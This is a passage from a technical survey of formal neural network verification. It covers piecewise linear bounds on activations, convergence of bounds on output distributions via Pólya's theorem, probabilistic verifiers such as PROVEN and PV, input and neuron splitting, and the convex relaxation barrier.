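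Wide layers usually have larger constants, because ‖W‖ adds up the absolute values of the weights in a row. Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 12 tanh neurons, and every weight after the first layer is 0.5 or −0.5. Each row then sums to 6, so the gap after the third layer is at most (1 + 6 + 36)δ = 43δ, and a linear output with weights of the same size raises this to 258δ. With h = 0.1, the gap is only guaranteed to be at most 0.25. Kofnov and colleagues trained a network of this shape to classify iris flowers from two measurements, and in their plots the bounds nearly coincide with the output at 10 segments per convex or concave part.

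### Products, maxima and softmax

Some networks also contain operations that are not increasing functions of one variable. Kofnov and colleagues rewrite several of these as small subnetworks made of increasing functions and linear maps. The absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the square is |x|², which works because squaring is increasing on non-negative numbers. A product then needs three squares:

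x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²].

The second derivative of a square is 2, so if x₁ and x₂ are known exactly, each square has a gap of at most h²/4 and the product has a gap of at most 3h²/8. However, when x₁ and x₂ are in [0, 1], interval propagation through the subnetwork gives [−1, 2] for the product, even though the product itself lies in [0, 1]. The next neuron's partition has to cover all of [−1, 2].

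For the maximum of two numbers they use

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|),

which ReLU units compute exactly. Errors already present in x₁ and x₂ can still grow. If both have a gap of e on each side, the sign rule applied inside this subnetwork can produce an upper gap of 3e. Since the maximum is increasing in both arguments, a verifier can instead take the maximum of the two upper bounds directly, which keeps the gap at e.

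Softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(xᵢ) by the sum of all of them. Its logarithm is

xᵢ − log(Σ e^(xⱼ)),

so a subnetwork can compute softmax with exponentials, a sum, a logarithm, a subtraction and a final exponential. (The paper prints the sum as starting at j = i, but it has to run over all the scores.) Here too the intervals become wider than necessary. With two scores in [0, 1], softmax lies between 0.269 and 0.731, while interval propagation through the subnetwork allows values from 0.184 to 1.36.

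The same idea extends the theorem to sine and GELU. If the slope of f is never below −c, then f(z) + cz is non-decreasing, and f is this function minus cz. For sine, c = 1 is enough, but the recursion then has to use K = 3 instead of 1, because the steepest slopes of the two parts are 2 and 1.

### The remaining search

Uniform convergence allows a verifier to settle almost every property if it can find the exact minimum of a ReLU network. Let F be the margin. If the minimum of Lₙ is positive, the property holds. If Uₙ(x) is negative at some x, then F(x) is also negative and x is a counterexample. One of these happens once the gap between Lₙ and Uₙ is everywhere smaller than the distance between F's minimum and zero. The refinement might go on forever only if that minimum is exactly zero.

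Finding that minimum is NP-hard, as the first section explained. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) describes verification with sigmoid or tanh activations as NP-complete, but NP-completeness is known only for verification with a tolerance. No known algorithm always solves the problem without a tolerance. The bounding networks replace it with a problem that is solvable but can take exponential time.

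The replacement is also much larger. With 10 segments on each side of zero, an upper or lower bound on tanh has 31 distinct lines: 20 secants on one side and 11 tangents on the other. Neighbouring segments share the tangent at their common breakpoint. If the pre-activation intervals all cross zero, the 36 tanh neurons of the iris network can require 36 × 2 × 31 = 2,232 ReLUs, more than seven times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. Schwartz and colleagues limit the total number of pieces because it determines how hard the final problem is for a mixed-integer solver, a program that handles linear constraints together with yes-or-no choices.

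Interval propagation can't replace the search, however fine the partition. Each activation bound has the same range as the activation, so propagating the box from neuron to neuron gives the same intervals as it does with the original activations. For σ(z) − σ(z − 1) in the first section, the lower bound stays at −0.762 for every n. Propagating through the separate ReLU units gives even wider intervals. The upper bound on tanh over [0, 2], written above with two units, takes values from 0 to 0.964, but subtracting the units' intervals gives [−1.036, 2].

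*Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha, 2020) proves that for any continuous function f on a compact domain and any δ > 0, there is a network whose interval bounds are within δ of f's true minimum and maximum on every box in the domain. The network can use almost any common activation function. The proof constructs the network specifically for f, from many parts that each approximate one slice of f's range, so it doesn't show that interval bounds converge on an already trained network.

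### How the linear regions multiply

A ReLU network divides its input box into regions on which it is linear, and an exact method may have to examine a large share of them. In the one-neuron chain, the number of regions grows slowly. Composing two increasing piecewise linear functions with p and r pieces gives at most p + r − 1 pieces, because the inner function crosses each breakpoint of the outer one at most once. Three layers with 31 pieces each therefore give at most 91 pieces.

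With several neurons per layer, a weighted sum can rise and fall repeatedly and cross the same breakpoint many times. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) bounds the number of pieces this can produce along a line. If the sum entering a neuron has B breakpoints and the activation has b, each of the sum's B + 1 pieces can cross all b of the activation's breakpoints. For activations with p pieces, the bound after m layers grows like (6p)ᵐ.

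Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, bound the number of regions in the whole input space. For m hidden layers of width w, activations with p pieces and d inputs, where d is at most w, there are at most

(pw)^(md)

regions. Doubling the number of pieces multiplies this limit by 2^(md), which is 64 for the iris network. Counting both copies of each neuron, w is 24, and the limit rises from 3.2 × 10¹⁵ with 5 segments per part to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ with 10. With more inputs the increase is far steeper.

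These are worst cases, and typical networks may have far fewer regions. Goujon and colleagues also study networks with random parameters, independent from layer to layer, whose average slopes stay bounded. In these networks, the expected number of breakpoints per unit length along a line grows at most in proportion to depth times width. For general piecewise linear activations, they conjecture a further factor equal to the number of breakpoints in the activation. Bounding networks don't meet the independence assumption, because they come from trained weights and use each weight in both copies of a neuron. The result therefore only suggests how their regions might grow along a line.

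## Pólya's theorem and bounds on the distribution of the output

If the input to a network is random, for example because of sensor noise, a verifier can ask how likely a bad output is, and not only whether one is possible. Let X be a random input from the box B with density φ, so that X lands in any part of B with a probability equal to the integral of φ over that part. The output F(X) then has the cdf

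G(y) = P(F(X) ≤ y),

which is the integral of φ over all inputs x with F(x) ≤ y. If F is a margin, 1 − G(0) is the probability that the network prefers the correct class to the rival. Kofnov and colleagues built their bounding networks in order to bound G, and they prove that the bounds on G converge uniformly if G has no jumps.

### From bounding networks to bounds on the cdf

Suppose L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in B. Every input with U(x) ≤ y also has F(x) ≤ y, and every input with F(x) ≤ y also has L(x) ≤ y. Therefore

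P(U(X) ≤ y) ≤ G(y) ≤ P(L(X) ≤ y).

The upper network gives the lower bound on the cdf, because larger outputs are less likely to stay at or below y.

For example, let F(x) = tanh(x) with X uniform on [0, 2]. The output is at most 0.5 with probability 0.275. If we bound tanh below by a single secant and above by its tangents at the two endpoints, this probability must lie between 0.250 and 0.519. If we divide [0, 2] into eight equal pieces and do the same on each, the bounds narrow to 0.274 and 0.277.

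In higher dimensions the verifier has to integrate φ over a complicated set. Since U is linear on each of its regions, the condition U(x) ≤ y cuts each region along a flat face. Kofnov and colleagues divide the part that satisfies the condition into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). If φ is a polynomial on each simplex, a known formula gives its integral exactly. They tested this on a ReLU network for the iris data whose two inputs had densities 6x(1 − x) and 12x²(1 − x). The exact cdf, computed at 100 values of y, agreed almost perfectly with an estimate from 100,000 random samples.

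Most densities, such as a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the box, are not piecewise polynomial. For these, the verifier needs simpler functions with φ_low ≤ φ ≤ φ_up, for instance constants on each simplex. The bounds on the cdf become

G_low(y) = ∫ φ_low(x) dx over all x with U(x) ≤ y,
G_up(y) = ∫ φ_up(x) dx over all x with L(x) ≤ y.

Kofnov and colleagues point out that G_low and G_up need not be cdfs. G_low may level off below 1, and G_up may be positive where G is zero.

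### The theorem and its proof

Cdfs Gₙ converge in distribution to a cdf G if Gₙ(y) tends to G(y) at every y where G is continuous. Pólya's theorem states that if G is continuous everywhere, this convergence is uniform. George Pólya proved it in a 1920 article on the central limit theorem. Kofnov and colleagues cite R. Ranga Rao's 1962 article *Relations between Weak and Uniform Convergence of Measures with Applications* for the theorem.

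The proof needs only a finite grid. Choose a whole number k. Because G is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, there are points y₁ < y₂ < … < yₖ₋₁ with G(yᵢ) = i/k. There are finitely many of them, so from some n onwards Gₙ is within 1/k of G at all of them. Now take any y between yᵢ₋₁ and yᵢ. Since Gₙ never decreases,

Gₙ(y) ≤ Gₙ(yᵢ) ≤ i/k + 1/k ≤ G(y) + 2/k,

where the last step uses G(y) ≥ (i − 1)/k. The same argument with yᵢ₋₁ gives Gₙ(y) ≥ G(y) − 2/k. To the left of y₁ and to the right of yₖ₋₁, the limits 0 and 1 take the place of the missing grid point. The largest gap is therefore at most 2/k, and k can be as large as we like.

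The proof requires only that Gₙ never decreases and that its values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore also covers bounds that start above 0 or never reach 1. Monotonicity also lets a verifier bound the whole cdf by evaluating its bounds at finitely many points. If a < b are neighbouring grid points, then G_low(a) ≤ G(y) ≤ G_up(b) for every y between them.

Pólya's theorem and Dini's theorem both turn pointwise convergence into uniform convergence, but they use monotonicity in different variables. Pólya's theorem requires each function to be monotone in y, but the sequence need not be monotone in n. Dini's theorem requires a sequence of continuous functions on a compact domain that is monotone in n, and each function may rise and fall in y. Both theorems also require a continuous limit. Without one, uniform convergence can fail, as it does for the functions xⁿ on [0, 1] from the first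 section. These functions increase in x and decrease in n, and xⁿ is even a cdf, that of the largest of n independent uniform random numbers, but their limit jumps at 1.

Secants and tangents converge to an activation function by the estimate Mh²/8, and the recursion through the layers extends this convergence to the network's output. Pólya's theorem is used only afterwards, when the verifier turns bounds on the output into bounds on its cdf. It couldn't replace the earlier steps, since a network's output generally rises in some parts of the box and falls in others.

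### The universal distribution approximation theorem

Kofnov and colleagues state their result for any continuous function F on a box, not just for networks. If X has a continuous density on the box, there are lower and upper bounds on G, the distribution function of F(X), that are built from ReLU networks and converge to G(y) at every y where G is continuous. If no single output value has positive probability, the convergence is uniform.

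The proof first uses the universal approximation theorem to get one ReLU network within ε of F and another within ε of φ. Shifting each network down and up by ε gives lower and upper bounds on F and φ, each within 2ε of the function it bounds. (For the upper bound on F, the paper has ε instead of 2ε.) Integrating these bounds as above gives G_low and G_up.

The proof then splits the error of each cdf bound into two parts. The error from using the wrong density is at most 2ε times the volume of the box, and the error from integrating over a slightly wrong set of inputs goes to zero at every continuity point of G. The bounds therefore converge in distribution, and by Pólya's theorem they converge uniformly when G is continuous.

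The last step has a small gap, because G_low may decrease. Let X have density 2(1 − x) on [0, 1], let F(x) = x, and let φ_low be the density minus 0.2, which is negative for x above 0.9. Then

G_low(y) = 1.8y − y²

rises to 0.81 at y = 0.9 and falls back to 0.80 at y = 1. The paper replaces G_low by zero where it is negative, which changes nothing here. The remedy is to replace φ_low itself by zero where it is negative. The result is still a sound lower bound on φ, since a density is never negative, and it is still a ReLU network. G_low then stays at 0.81 from y = 0.9 onwards, and Pólya's theorem applies.

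A direct estimate avoids the gap and also gives a rate. If U exceeds F by at most δ everywhere, then

G(y − δ) ≤ P(U(X) ≤ y) ≤ G(y).

If φ_low is also within η of φ, the lower cdf bound is off by at most G(y) − G(y − δ) plus η times the volume of the box. A continuous cdf is uniformly continuous, so this error goes to zero uniformly in y as δ and η go to zero, whether or not G_low is monotone. If the output has a density that never exceeds D, the first term is at most Dδ. For smooth activations and a fixed network, δ shrinks with the square of the mesh, and so does this term.

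However, the output's density can be infinite even when the input's is not. In the earlier example, tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) with X uniform on [0, 2], the output peaks at about 0.300. The curve is flat near its peak, so the output is within 0.001 of the maximum with probability 0.07. An upper network that is too high by 0.001 everywhere therefore gives a lower cdf bound of 0.93 at the maximum, where G is 1. This error shrinks with √δ, so halving the mesh only halves it. The effect is strongest with one input, because with d inputs the part of the box where the output is within δ of a smooth peak usually has a volume proportional to δ^(d/2).

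### Outputs with point masses

Let X be uniform on [−1, 1] and let Y = ReLU(X). Half of all inputs give the output 0, so G jumps from 0 to 1/2 at y = 0. The upper bounds Y + 1/n converge uniformly to Y, but they are always positive. Hence

P(Y + 1/n ≤ 0) = 0 for every n, while G(0) = 1/2,

and the gap of 1/2 never closes. The lower bounds Y − 1/n behave differently. Their cdfs converge to G at every y, including 0, because a cdf is continuous from the right. But at y = −1/(2n) they are already above 1/2 while G is 0, so this convergence isn't uniform either.

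Secants and tangents would not cause this failure for a single ReLU, since the construction puts a breakpoint at the kink and both bounds are then exact. They can cause it when a curved activation follows. Let

Z = ReLU(X) − ReLU(−X − ½),

which is 0 whenever X lies between −½ and 0, and let the output be tanh(Z + 0.3). A quarter of all inputs give exactly tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.291. The pre-activation interval of the tanh neuron is [−0.2, 1.3]. If the verifier cuts it at 0 and keeps halving the pieces, 0.3 never becomes a breakpoint, so the upper bound on tanh stays strictly above the function there. The lower cdf bound at tanh(0.3) then never exceeds 1/4, although the true value is 1/2. Adding a breakpoint at 0.3 removes the problem.

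If the input has a density, the output of a ReLU network has a point mass exactly when the network is constant on some region of positive probability. This happens, for instance, where every neuron of one layer is inactive. If the 12 neurons of a layer were each inactive half the time, independently, all of them would be inactive for one input in 4,096. The output of a network built only from linear maps and sigmoid or tanh has no point mass unless the network is constant on the whole box. Such networks are analytic functions, and a non-constant analytic function takes any given value only on a set of volume zero.

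If the input has no density, the output of any network can have point masses. For example, if x₁ is uniform on [0, 1] and x₂ is always 1 − x₁, the output x₁ + x₂ is always 1, even though the network is not constant on any region.

A user who needs only one threshold can often avoid a point mass by moving the threshold slightly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses this argument to justify requiring that the output have zero probability of equalling the threshold. A network has only finitely many flat regions that could violate this requirement.

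### PROVEN and the limits of a single pair of lines

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, bound the same probabilities with far less computation. They take the two linear functions that CROWN finds below and above the margin and use them in place of L and U. The distribution of a linear function is often easy to compute. If the inputs are normally distributed, so is any weighted sum of them. If they are independent, symmetric and within ε of their means, Hoeffding's inequality gives

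P(margin > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²)),

where A holds the coefficients of the lower line, ‖A‖² is the sum of their squares and μ > 0 is the line's value at the centre of the box.

This can certify more noise than a worst-case bound because independent disturbances rarely all push in the same direction. With 784 inputs and equal coefficients a, the worst case needs μ > 784εa, while a probability of 99.99 percent needs only μ ≥ 120εa. The gain in practice is much smaller, because a larger ε also means wider pre-activation intervals and looser lines. For MNIST networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues report a certified radius 76 percent larger than CROWN's with ReLU and 31 percent larger with tanh. For a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10, the gain is 5 percent. (Their description of the experiment confines the noise to the worst-case radius, where the prediction can't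 change at all. The comparison makes sense only if the noise fills the larger radius, as their formula assumes.)

CROWN's lines are valid only inside the box, and normally distributed noise can fall outside it. PROVEN requires the radius to be at least three standard deviations so that 99.7 percent of the distribution lies inside, but that figure holds only for a single pixel. At exactly three standard deviations, 784 independent pixels all stay inside in only 12 percent of draws. A sound lower bound therefore has to subtract the probability that the noise leaves the box.

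PROVEN also has no partition to refine. For tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) with X uniform on [0, 2], the output is below 0.35 with probability 1. CROWN's upper line with midpoint tangents is 0.342 + 0.039x, which is at most 0.35 only when x is near 0, so PROVEN's lower bound on that probability is 0.11.

### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius and colleagues obtain convergent bounds from the same kind of lines by splitting the input box. Their algorithm, PV, runs a method such as CROWN on each part. If the lower bound on the margin is at least zero, the part is safe, and if the upper bound is negative, it is unsafe. Otherwise PV splits it again, starting with the parts that have the highest probability. At any time,

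P(safe parts) ≤ P(margin ≥ 0) ≤ 1 − P(unsafe parts),

and the difference between the two limits is the probability of the undecided parts.

The condition on the threshold matters here for the same reason as in Pólya's theorem. If the margin is exactly zero on a whole region, convergent bounds may stay slightly below and slightly above zero on every part of it, and the region's probability then remains undecided however far the partition is refined. When the condition holds, the algorithm can also decide statements that combine several probabilities, such as a fairness rule that a disadvantaged group's approval rate must be at least 80 percent of an advantaged group's.

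Computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. PV still took 21 seconds on average for an ACAS Xu study that took SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, 33 minutes.

Where the verifier splits makes a large difference. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the network on random inputs, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which leaves large boxes on either side for CROWN to decide. On one ACAS Xu network, this method bounded the safety probability between 0.9847 and 1.0000 in 47 seconds. ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs exactly through ReLU layers but drops the least likely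 ones, gave 0.9337 to 0.9972 in 316 seconds. Since both ranges are sound, the probability must lie between 0.9847 and 0.9972.

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops once the undecided probability is below a chosen ε, but they don't state the condition on the threshold that such a proof needs. Their experiments use a weaker rule, which stops once no single undecided box has a probability above ε. The total undecided probability can then remain large. It was between 0.015 and 0.076 on the ACAS Xu networks, and 0.65 for one property of a rocket landing controller with nine inputs.

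*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of ReLU pre-activations instead of the input. In each case, linear bounds on the margin and on the split neurons reduce the problem to computing the probability that X satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Once the signs of all neurons are fixed, the bounds are exact. The table shows how often each method decided within 120 seconds whether a property holds with probability at least 95 percent. The last column gives the better of two versions.

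| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV, splits inputs | BaB-prob, splits neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the input works best with four or five inputs and becomes impractical with hundreds, since halving every side of a box with 784 inputs produces 2^784 parts. But BaB-prob's answers have a weaker guarantee in these experiments, because Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities of many simultaneous inequalities by random sampling instead of computing them, which is slow. The estimates have a confidence above 99.99 percent on nearly all problems.

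### Uncertain bounds and uncertain inputs

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) also uses sampling, but at an earlier stage. It estimates the pre-activation intervals from random inputs, which makes them narrower and the lines tighter. With 4,603 samples, for example, one can be 99 percent confident that at most one input in a thousand gives a value below the smallest one sampled. This doesn't show how far below those values fall, so the paper also uses extreme value theory to limit the size of the error. Unlike in PV, where the probability describes the input and the bounds on that probability are certain, the bounds here may be wrong. The sample would nearly always miss an interval one millionth long, like the one in the first section.

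All the methods that bound G assume that the distribution of X is known, including how the inputs depend on one another. This assumption can affect the bounds more than the mesh does. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and both uniform on [0, 1], their sum is at most 0.5 with probability 0.125. If nothing is known about their dependence, that probability can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, carry lower and upper cdfs for each input, along with bounds on the inputs' dependence, through the network. This gives lower and upper bounds on the output's cdf that hold for every input distribution consistent with the initial bounds. ReLU's point mass at zero is a problem here too. Its size is uncertain because the cdfs are, so the method has to merge all the intervals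 that might reach zero into one, which loses precision. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method.

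## Splitting inputs and neurons when each activation gets one line per side

A verifier that bounds each activation with one line above and one below can refine its bounds in three ways. It can split the input box into smaller boxes and bound the network on each. It can split a single neuron's pre-activation interval in two and treat the halves as separate cases. Or it can give each activation several linear pieces and use a solver to search over them. CROWN and DeepPoly do none of this themselves, so the program that calls them has to determine what to split and when to stop.

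### How fast input splitting closes the gap

Let w be the length of the input box's longest side. Interval propagation multiplies widths by at most a fixed factor per layer, so every pre-activation interval has a width h of at most Cw, where C depends only on the network. Back-substitution gives intervals with the same bound but a different constant.

Every line that CROWN or DeepPoly uses to bound sigmoid or tanh touches the curve somewhere on the interval, and its slope equals the curve's slope at some point of the interval (for a secant, by the mean value theorem). If the activation's second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value and the interval has width h, the slopes of the line and the curve differ by at most Mh anywhere on the interval. Since the two meet somewhere on the interval, they are never more than Mh² apart.

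Back-substitution replaces each neuron by a line and multiplies the error by that neuron's coefficient. The coefficients stay bounded as the box shrinks, because no line is steeper than the activation. If A bounds the sum of their absolute values over all neurons, the final linear lower bound L satisfies

F(x) − L(x) ≤ A·M·C²·w² for every x in the box.

The verifier minimises L over the box exactly, so the same limit applies to its final bound. Halving every side of the box cuts the limit to a quarter.

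When a ReLU's interval straddles zero, the secant can be h/4 above the function and the lower line can be up to h/2 below it, so the error shrinks only in proportion to w.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, prove a result of this kind for networks with one ReLU layer and the full triangle relaxation. The error is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest part (the greatest distance between two of its points), and it goes to zero if one constant works for all parts. Their proof picks an input at which every neuron reaches its lower limit at once, and no such input exists if two neurons have opposite weights. A direct estimate avoids this step. If neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weight cᵢ, its secant adds at most cᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ)/4 to the output's error when cᵢ is positive and nothing otherwise.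 Since uᵢ − lᵢ is at most the length of wᵢ times the diameter D, the total error is at most

(D/4) · Σ max(cᵢ, 0)·‖wᵢ‖.

This constant is the same for every part, so the convergence they describe does hold.

The main difficulty is the number of boxes. Halving every side of a box with d inputs makes 2^d boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Cutting the error limit by a factor of 100 requires sides 10 times shorter with a smooth activation, which makes 10⁵ boxes for five inputs, and sides 100 times shorter with ReLU, which makes 10¹⁰. Verifiers use fewer boxes in practice because they split only the unresolved ones, usually one side at a time. With ReLU, a box also contributes an error only if some neuron changes sign inside it.

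The running example, y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 2], has one input, so each halving only doubles the number of boxes. The table gives the lowest and highest bounds over all the boxes. The true range is 0 to 0.300.

| Equal boxes | Midpoint tangents, lower | Midpoint tangents, upper | Best single lines, lower | Best single lines, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.069 | 0.420 | −0.005 | 0.382 |
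| 2 | −0.010 | 0.393 | 0 | 0.312 |
| 4 | −0.001 | 0.322 | 0 | 0.304 |
| 8 | −0.0002 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.301 |

With two boxes, the best lines prove that y stays below 0.35, which no choice of lines could prove on the undivided interval. The midpoint tangents need four boxes to prove the same bound. Halving the interval once improves their bound only a little, because the tangent on [0, 1] touches the curve at 0.5 and is loosest at 1, close to where y peaks.

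### Choosing where to cut the input

Splitting along the input axes can fail on very simple properties. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use a network that computes the larger of two inputs in [0, 1]:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

The output never exceeds 1. On the full square, y − x ranges over [−1, 1], so the secant gives ReLU(y − x) ≤ (y − x + 1)/2 and an upper bound of 3/2 on the output. Hjort and Rezine show that the bound stays above 1 however many times the verifier halves the range of x. Halving both ranges repeatedly also leaves it above 1. On the small square where both inputs lie in [1 − s, 1], the bound is 1 + s/2, which approaches 1 at the linear rate as s shrinks.

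A single cut along the line y = x solves the problem, because the ReLU is then linear on each side. Hjort and Rezine make such cuts by taking the linear bounds that symbolic propagation has already computed for a neuron and changing coordinates so that the cut becomes one face of a new box. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, their tool needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a verifier that halves input ranges, in 94 percent of cases. In one case it needed 64 where ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 12 percent of cases, because each cut requires solving linear programs to find the new limits.

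Anderson and colleagues choose which neuron to cut along by multiplying each positive output weight by the height of that neuron's triangle, −lu/(u − l), and taking the neuron with the largest product. They call this partition optimal, but it minimises an upper bound on the error and may not minimise the error itself. In a small test, they tried to certify a one-layer iris classifier around ten inputs. Cutting along the top-ranked neuron certified all ten, while cutting along either of the other two certified none. The lowest-ranked cut gave the same bound as no cut.

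A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021), warns that such useless cuts can occur in general. Partitioning the input never loosens the linear programming bound, but a badly chosen partition may leave it unchanged.

### Splitting a neuron with GenBaB

Splitting a neuron's pre-activation interval at a point p creates two cases, z ≤ p and z ≥ p, however many inputs the network has. For ReLU the natural choice is p = 0, which makes the neuron linear in both cases. Curved activations have no such point, so the verifier must choose both the neuron and p. GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method for general nonlinear functions, chooses both.

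GenBaB first bounds the network without splitting. If that doesn't prove the property, it keeps a pool of subproblems, each with its own set of pre-activation intervals. It repeatedly takes a subproblem from the pool, splits one neuron and bounds both cases. If the lower bound on the margin is positive for a case, GenBaB discards that case. Otherwise, it adds the case to the pool. It stops when the pool is empty or time runs out.

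The choice of neuron matters even in the running example. With the best lines, splitting the first neuron's interval [0, 2] at 1 leaves the upper bound at 0.382, because the looseness comes from the secant under the second neuron, which this split doesn't change. Splitting the second neuron's interval [0, 1] at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.312, as much as halving the input does.

Bounding the network after every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the result. During the first run, it stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input. To score a candidate, it redraws the lines for the activation that follows the neuron, propagates the output bound back to that neuron, and substitutes the stored bounds to get a bound in terms of the input. An earlier rule, BaBSR, stops propagating sooner and drops the remaining linear terms. Shi and colleagues found that its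 estimates are often too imprecise for functions other than ReLU.

The branching points come from a table. For a function with one input, GenBaB measures a split by the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces:

∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dz.

Before verification starts, the method finds the best split point p for every pair of bounds (l, u) on a fine grid. During verification it looks up the closest pair, and it uses the midpoint if the table gives no valid point. For tanh on [0, 2], with secants below and midpoint tangents above, the area between the bounds is 0.559 without a split, 0.124 after a split at 1 and 0.118 after the best split, at about 0.90. The midpoint is nearly as good here, but it can be a poor choice for a function such as sine, which bends several times.

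When the verifier splits a neuron at z = p, it computes new lines for that neuron on each narrower interval and keeps the other neurons' old intervals to save time. It also has to apply the constraint z ≤ p on one side and z ≥ p on the other, because back-substitution would otherwise look for the worst input in the whole box.

Take the case z₁ ≤ 1 in the running example. With the midpoint tangent on [0, 1] for the first neuron and the old secant for the second, back-substitution gives

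y ≤ 0.069 + 0.406x.

Over the full box [0, 2], the right side reaches 0.880, although this case contains only inputs up to 1. Since 1 − z₁ is never negative here, the verifier may add any non-negative multiple β of it:

y ≤ 0.069 + 0.406x + β(1 − x).

With β = 0.406, the terms in x cancel and the bound falls to 0.475. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier that penalises violations of the condition, and the verifier can optimise it together with the slopes of the lines by gradient descent.

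The result, 0.475, is still looser than the bound of 0.420 before the split, because the tangent point has moved from 1 to 0.5. So a split can loosen the bound if a fixed rule chooses the lines. A verifier can prevent this by keeping the parent's bound whenever it is tighter, or by optimising the tangent point, which gives 0.381 here.

VeriNet, a verifier for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, chooses which neurons to split by estimating how much each one contributes to the looseness of the output bounds. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) describes the method. VeriNet carries one linear equation per neuron through the network, together with a table of errors. Each entry records how much an equation could change if an earlier neuron followed its upper line instead of its lower one, so the entries for the output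 indicate which neurons loosen its bounds most.

### Several linear pieces and a solver

The third approach describes each activation by several pieces from the start. An early example is *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010), which verifies sigmoid networks by bounding the activation on each piece with constants. This turns the network into a Boolean combination of linear constraints, such as "if z is between 0.9 and 1, the output is between σ(0.9) and σ(1)". HySAT, a solver for such combinations, then searches for an input that violates the property.

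If the solver finds no violation, the original network is safe, because the constraints allow everything the network can do. If it finds one, the verifier has to check it on the original network, because the violation may be spurious, meaning that the constraints allow it but the network doesn't produce it. If it is spurious, the verifier refines the abstraction and searches again.

In the running example, constant bounds fail to prove y < 0.35 when each tanh neuron has 16 equal pieces. At x = 1, they allow the first neuron to output tanh(1) and the second to output tanh(0.4375), so y could be 0.35002. This counterexample is spurious, because the real value of y is 0.299. With 17 pieces, the largest y they allow is 0.347, which proves the property. With sloped lines, two pieces on the second neuron are enough.

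OVERT (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2022) uses sloped pieces. It checks whether a machine with nonlinear dynamics stays safe over a fixed number of time steps when a neural network controls it. OVERT replaces the nonlinear functions in the dynamics with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds that are as tight as possible for the number of pieces. Tools for ReLU networks can handle these bounds and so analyse the dynamics and the controller together. The bounding networks of Kofnov and colleagues apply a similar idea to the activations themselves.

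A mixed-integer solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each piece. Let piece i run from gᵢ₋₁ to gᵢ and carry the line aᵢz + dᵢ. The solver receives variables bᵢ, each 0 or 1 and adding up to 1, and variables rᵢ with

gᵢ₋₁bᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ gᵢbᵢ, z = Σ rᵢ, output = Σ (aᵢrᵢ + dᵢbᵢ).

If bⱼ = 1, every other rᵢ must be zero, so z = rⱼ lies in piece j and the output is given by that piece's line. When the pieces are bounds, the last equation becomes two inequalities, one for the upper lines and one for the lower lines.

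A solver usually starts by letting the bᵢ take fractional values. The constraints then describe only the convex hull of all the pieces, which is no smaller than the convex hull of the activation. The extra pieces therefore don't help until the solver starts to fix the bᵢ. Fixing one restricts the neuron to part of its interval, so using several pieces with a solver amounts to neuron splitting with breakpoints chosen in advance.

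### The convex relaxation barrier

Without splitting, even the tightest convex relaxation of each neuron leaves a gap between the computed bound and the network's true minimum output. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, considers the smallest output, P, that is possible when each activation is bounded below by its convex envelope and above by its concave envelope on a fixed pre-activation interval. Any other convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on the same intervals, including the lines used by CROWN and DeepPoly, give a minimum of at most P.

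Some verifiers start from the dual problem instead. They keep the exact activations but move the network's equations into the quantity to be minimised, each with a multiplier, and search for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, the best bound from this dual problem is exactly P, even though the activations are not relaxed. In the running example, the barrier on the upper side is 0.382, which the best single lines already reach.

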